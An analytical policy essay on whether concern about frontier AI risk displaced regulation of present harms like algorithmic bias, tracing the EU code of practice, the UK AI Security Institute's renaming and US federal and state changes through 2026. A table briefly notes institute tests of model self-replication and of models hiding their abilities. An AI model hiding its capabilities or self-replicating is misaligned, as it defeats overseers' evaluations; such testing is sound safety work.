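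Under the final Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk". The law defines this as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and that can spread widely and affect health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. That definition is too broad for engineers to work from, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The drafters had to list the risks that every signatory must treat as systemic. Frontier risks and present harms were both candidates for that list, which made it the closest test in legal text of whether concern about the former displaced regulation of the latter.

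In the first draft, of November 2024, the drafters named six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that bias came last on the drafters' list and that they had treated it "quite narrowly". The drafters had also left privacy off the list, and had asked for advice on how to handle AI-generated intimate images.

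Discrimination moved to the optional list of risks in the third draft of the code of practice, in March 2025, not in the second draft, as some later accounts say. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated December 2024, kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five compulsory risks and gave the example of a model whose discriminatory patterns carry over into many downstream systems. The confusion probably comes from a second list in the same draft, of "additional risks for consideration", which included privacy and non-consensual intimate images.

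The drafters made a legal argument that a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that discrimination fits this definition poorly because a small, old model can discriminate too. On this view, other rules, including the Act's own duties for high-risk systems, cover the remaining risks. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT's European office replied that the drafters had read the definition too narrowly by requiring a causal link between a model's advanced capabilities and the risk. The Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. Several of the Act's negotiators also objected, telling the Commission that lawmakers had meant developers to assess risks to fundamental rights and that a code could not narrow what the law required.

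The objectors have the better argument about what lawmakers intended, since the preamble is explicit. But the negotiators also agreed the definition, and the drafters' reading of it is plausible. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) also protested about intimate images and child abuse material, but the drafters had never put those on the compulsory list, and discrimination is the only risk that lost its place altogether.

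The drafters partly retreated in the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), published that July. Appendix 1.4 specifies four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation working on responsible AI, explains that signatories must also look for other systemic risks among the types in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights. So a company has to consider whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but it may conclude that this isn't a systemic risk, which it can't do for biological weapons.

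This is the best evidence for displacement in the EU's record. A present harm lost its compulsory place on a list where the main frontier risks kept theirs, because it did not clearly fit the law's category for the most capable models. Richards and colleagues had warned in 2023 that rules designed around very advanced AI might suit present problems badly, and that is roughly what happened here. Parliament's June 2023 text suggests what people lost, because it would have required developers of foundation models in general, not only those with the most capable models, to examine risks to fundamental rights.

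Concern about frontier risk was not the only force narrowing the rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google told member states in September 2023 that the law should cover "only the most capable foundation models" when deployed for high-risk uses. A company that wants fewer duties and a researcher worried about bioweapons can favour the same threshold for different reasons. Industry did not unite behind the code's list of risks either. Hugging Face hosts openly available models, and its comments on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, favour attention to "more immediate concerns" over predictions about technology years away.

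It is also unclear how much the compulsory place in the code mattered. The code covers models, not the hiring or credit systems that companies build with them, and most of the Act's protection against discrimination comes from its duties for those systems. But the argument that other laws deal with discrimination depends on those laws being in force, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems were still more than a year from applying when the drafters finished the code.

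### The 2026 amendment

On 29 June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and postpones the duties for high-risk systems. Duties in areas such as employment, education, policing and border control had been due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products will start on 2 August 2028, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Lawmakers did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

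The duties for models have applied since August 2025, and the gap between them and the main duties on hiring or policing systems has grown from 12 months to 28. On dates alone, that looks like displacement. But lawmakers had agreed the original order in 2023, and it put the bans, which deal with present harms, first. The bans have applied since February 2025.

The stated reasons for the delay had little to do with frontier risk. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. After negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, DW reported that Parliament said the postponement would prevent legal uncertainty. Governments also shared a willingness to slow the introduction of the rules to "reduce the impact on European businesses", according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*.

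The disputes in the negotiations fit these reasons. One round of talks collapsed after 12 hours over how the Act should interact with rules for particular industries (MLex's *EU policymakers fall short of agreeing on AI Act amendments*), and the same subject took up much of the final night. Ten countries, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for clearer rules on the overlap with machinery law and more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. France, Germany and Italy were the three governments that had fought binding rules for foundation models in 2023. They had fairly consistently wanted lighter rules for European industry, whichever kind of harm the rules addressed.

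It is harder to rule out that work on models slowed the standards for high-risk systems by taking up officials' attention. The Commission finished its code for models in July 2025, only a few weeks before the duties on models began, while the high-risk standards fell behind. But different people did most of the work, since European standards bodies write the standards and experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code. The standards also have to cover uses ranging from exam grading to medical devices, which is a good reason for them to take longer.

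Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban "nudification" systems, a present harm. The ban's supporters got their chance at the turn of the year, when users of the social network X caused a scandal by getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people. It is now illegal in the EU to sell an AI system for making such content, to sell one without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, or to use one for that purpose. The ban covers images, video and audio, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. In about a year, intimate deepfakes went from a risk that the code's drafters left to companies' judgement to a prohibited practice, while the duties on frontier models stayed in place. The scandal's role suggests that legislators respond to events at least as much as to any settled ranking of risks.

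The amendment also gave the Commission's AI Office, set up mainly to supervise general-purpose models, more work on everyday AI. Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the Act (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*), and the AI Office handles the Commission's part. It will now also oversee some systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, according to *EU agree simplification of AI rules*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. This is a modest sign of spillover from frontier risk to present harms, but national authorities keep control of some of the most sensitive uses, in areas such as policing, border management and finance.

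By early December 2026, the original bans had applied for 22 months and the duties on general-purpose models for 16. In August, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models. Companies had until 2 December to comply with the nudification ban, so regulators have had almost no time to enforce it. The Act's main duties on software that screens job applicants will not apply for another year.

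## Britain and the United States in 2025 and 2026: a renamed institute and a revoked order

In Britain, which had no AI Act to postpone, the dispute was about the remit of the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the country's main new institution from 2023. When it launched in November 2023, ministers said it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

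On its face, this is what critics had predicted: a body that owed its existence to frontier risk had dropped a present harm.

### The institute's work before 2025

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four likely subjects for the institute's early model tests: dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cybercrime, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Because the institute was never a regulator, taking bias out of its remit could deprive the public of evidence about bias without removing anyone's legal protection.

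The institute did some work on bias. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, recommend careers to them. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers designed the test so that bias would cause measurable harm, in this case lower earnings.

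They planned to study psychological effects next, as well as "epistemic" effects on what people believe. The institute then wrote little about bias in accounts of its own work. The headline results in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, from May 2024, came from tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, safeguards and autonomous systems. In *Our First Year*, published that November, Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote that it concentrated on "the gravest of risks", although it still tested models for their impact on society.

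### What Kyle changed

Kyle defended the new name in a statement to Parliament and a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, both dated 24 February. In the statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said that the name better reflected the priorities staff had "always focussed on", and that their work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. In the letter, he said more firmly that the institute "will not focus on" such issues (Kyle, 2025).

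Most of the effort had gone where he said, but he wrongly implied that nothing had changed. The written remit had included bias, and staff had run experiments on it. Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director later in 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on present harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He kept loss of control, the most speculative frontier risk, in scope too, citing Yoshua Bengio's international report to argue that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The new boundary therefore separates crime, national security and loss of control from discrimination and speech, rather than present harms from future ones.

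| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle, February 2025 | Institute's published work afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Priority for testing | Priority | Continued |
| Loss of control | Priority for testing | Kept as a possible future risk | Tests of self-replication and of models hiding their abilities |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime only | New team | Criminal misuse became one of six risk areas |
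| Manipulation and psychological harm | Part of effects on society | Not mentioned | Studies of persuasion and emotional dependence |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of effects on society | Excluded | Not one of the six risk areas |

Research on social effects continued and in some respects grew. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes "human influence" and "societal resilience". The second was a new activity for 2025 and covers over-reliance on AI and threats to economic stability from labour market changes. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen summarised the institute's studies of nearly 100,000 people and told an audience of AI safety researchers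 that "this isn't a future risk".

The institute chose social effects that are "closely coupled with capability progress", such as persuasion. Its researchers found that larger models are more persuasive, but discrimination doesn't reliably get worse with capability. The drafters of the EU's code of practice used much the same reasoning when they made assessing discrimination optional a month after Kyle's announcement. In Britain, this was only one of several reasons for leaving out bias.

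### What critics objected to

The most direct objection came from Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI. He was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for the harms the government had promised to tackle through it. Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that Birtwistle saw a move away from safety towards national security. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

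Khlaaf (2025), chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, worried instead that the renamed institute's work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory might superficially clear frontier models for military use. She wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry, and did not mention bias. Birtwistle blamed a preoccupation with national security and Khlaaf wanted more rigorous scrutiny of frontier systems, but neither blamed concern about extinction.

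### Where the bias work went

Kyle's main assurance was that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on "AI assurance" (ways to check that systems are trustworthy), but both efforts had problems.

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which had opened in October 2023, had five weeks left when Kyle cited it. Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge Applicant Briefing* (2023) had required every project to end by 31 March 2025, so the renaming didn't cut it short. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme paid just over £465,000 to four projects. By comparison, the taskforce that became the institute had started with £100 million.

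All four project teams found some bias in the systems they examined. One team gave several language models near-identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups and sexes. The models' rankings showed racial and gender bias, but its direction varied by job. DSIT concluded that the lessons should inform future work but announced no successor scheme.

DSIT had also just disbanded the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had led the work on assurance. The unit was previously the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose advisory board ministers had closed in 2023. On 22 January 2025, three weeks before Kyle's announcement, the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) explained that DSIT was dividing the unit's staff among other teams. Those working on assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and those working on algorithmic transparency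 went to the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services.

In October 2025 the minister Ian Murray gave Parliament two accounts of where the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had gone, and they are hard to reconcile. On the 20th, Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, listed the Government Digital Service among the bodies that the unit had moved into. The next day he said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service. He also said the unit had employed about 33 full-time staff in spring 2024, but did not say how many people were now doing equivalent work.

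Some of the work survived. In December 2025 the Government Digital Service launched a new ethics framework for officials who build or buy AI (*Building trust in data and AI*, 2025). The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforce equality and data protection law, told DSIT they were continuing their work on AI. But the framework is for government, so a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software still depends on those regulators and on laws that predate the debate.

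### Why Britain dropped bias

If concern about frontier risk had displaced work on bias, one would expect officials to say that they needed the staff or money for more serious dangers. The institute did give priority to severe risks when it had only two dozen researchers, which is some evidence that the two kinds of work competed there. But without concern about frontier AI, neither the institute nor its discontinued career-advice experiment would have existed. The break-up of the older ethics unit was the bigger loss, and DSIT gave a different reason for that, saying it wanted specialists closer to the teams promoting adoption of AI.

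Growth and national security explain more of what ministers said at the time. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* presents the renaming as a way to build public confidence and "unleash" economic growth, and announces an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. That same week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. The mention of freedom of speech is odd, because it wasn't one of the institute's founding priorities, so it didn't need removing. Kyle may have wanted to reassure people, particularly in Washington, who saw AI safety as a cover for censorship, although no published document confirms this.

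The institute's name changed more than its safety work did, since research on loss of control continued. The best explanation is that the institute had already moved away from work on bias for technical reasons, and a government interested in growth and security then made that shift official. Concern about frontier risk contributed to the shift, but there is little evidence that it prompted Kyle's decision.

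### What replaced Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda to cancel, including others on racial equity, policing, climate and migration. Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", and he mentions AI only in the list. He also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled orders.

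Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. Over the following months, the parts of Biden's programme fared differently from one another.

| Part of Biden's programme | What happened in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Reports from developers of the largest models | The duty ended. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never completed it |
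| Government tests of frontier models | Continued by agreement with companies, under a renamed institute |
| Minimum practices for agencies' own AI | OMB replaced them in April with a looser version |
| Guidance for federal contractors on AI and discrimination | Lost much of its basis when Trump revoked a 1965 order on contractors' employment practices |

The new OMB memo, M-25-21, still requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, provide human oversight and let people appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply. But OMB dropped the explicit instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination.

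A second order did more to weaken protection against biased software. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, which can make an employer or lender liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. These rules matter for AI because victims can rarely prove that a company using hiring software meant to discriminate. The statutes remain, and people can still sue under some of them, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing their disparate impact provisions.

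The United States ended its only binding duty on frontier risk but kept the institution that dealt with it. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). Yet he told the centre to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The centre stayed within the standards agency NIST and became industry's main contact for testing (NIST, 2025). In *Commerce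 Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie saw the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

The institute did lose part of its mission. When Harris announced it in London, it was also meant to produce guidance on algorithmic discrimination, which is not on Lutnick's list. The White House's AI Action Plan made the preference clearer in July by recommending that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that NIST delete references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

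### Did present harms gain?

Federal protection against discrimination weakened after the frontier-safety agenda lost official support in Washington, whereas a zero-sum account predicts that it would have strengthened. But this is a weak test of the displacement claim, because the new government opposed much AI regulation in general.

Deregulation accounts well for the end of the reporting duty, but it doesn't fully explain why the administration took fairness out of the rules for its own agencies and edited a voluntary NIST guide. An administration interested only in reducing burdens on companies had no need to do either. Those changes fit Trump's separate campaign against diversity and equity policies, which also covered subjects unrelated to AI.

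Regulation of intimate deepfakes did expand in May 2025, when Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate had already passed a version in December 2024, when Biden's order was still in force, so the Act's passage while frontier safety was out of favour is weak evidence for displacement. Like Kyle, Trump acted on a present harm he could treat as a crime and withdrew from one that required judgements about fairness between groups.

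### Colorado and California

Federal action against state laws shows the same preference. A 2024 Colorado law requires developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025 the state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, after businesses complained about the cost and difficulty of complying.

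That December, after Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He used Colorado's law as his example, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override many state rules but spare those on child safety. He didn't give concern about frontier risk as a reason, and the order also threatened state laws on frontier models.

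California offers a better test, because its government was willing to regulate. In autumn 2025 Governor Newsom, who had vetoed the main frontier bill in 2024, signed laws on both kinds of harm within about two weeks:

- SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers.
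- SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It adds protections for children and lets injured users sue.

Passing the first didn't prevent the second. In the same weeks, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill to restrict employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. A displacement theorist could cite that veto, but Newsom objected that the bill's rules were too broad for businesses, much as he had objected to the frontier bill a year earlier. In California, as in Brussels, the burden on companies influenced a bill's fate more than whether the harm was present or future.

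### The position in late 2026

Frontier risk is high on the political agenda again, partly because models have become much better at hacking. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks, the second model to do so.

The main US measure against present harms to take effect this year, a requirement that platforms remove intimate deepfakes, came from the 2025 agenda and began in May. Federal officials dropped the discrimination rules because they objected to equity policy, and stronger models don't affect that objection. Renewed worry about hacking or loss of control therefore gives them little reason to restore the rules.

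In Britain, the gap in institutional support between frontier AI risk and present harms has widened. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that Kyle had said would handle bias. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and created an AI Taskforce there to pursue growth and public sector reform. The culture department took over the Government Digital Service, online safety and misinformation. Burnham's government did not say which department would take over work on AI bias in the wider economy.

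In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop argues that the split will make AI policy harder to coordinate, since the minister for AI now works across two departments and controls neither the digital service nor its AI team. The government's stated aims were growth and devolution, so the split isn't evidence that concern about frontier risk displaced work on bias. But the AI Security Institute has kept its name, mission and staff through the reorganisation, while officials working on bias have lost their own unit and then their department.
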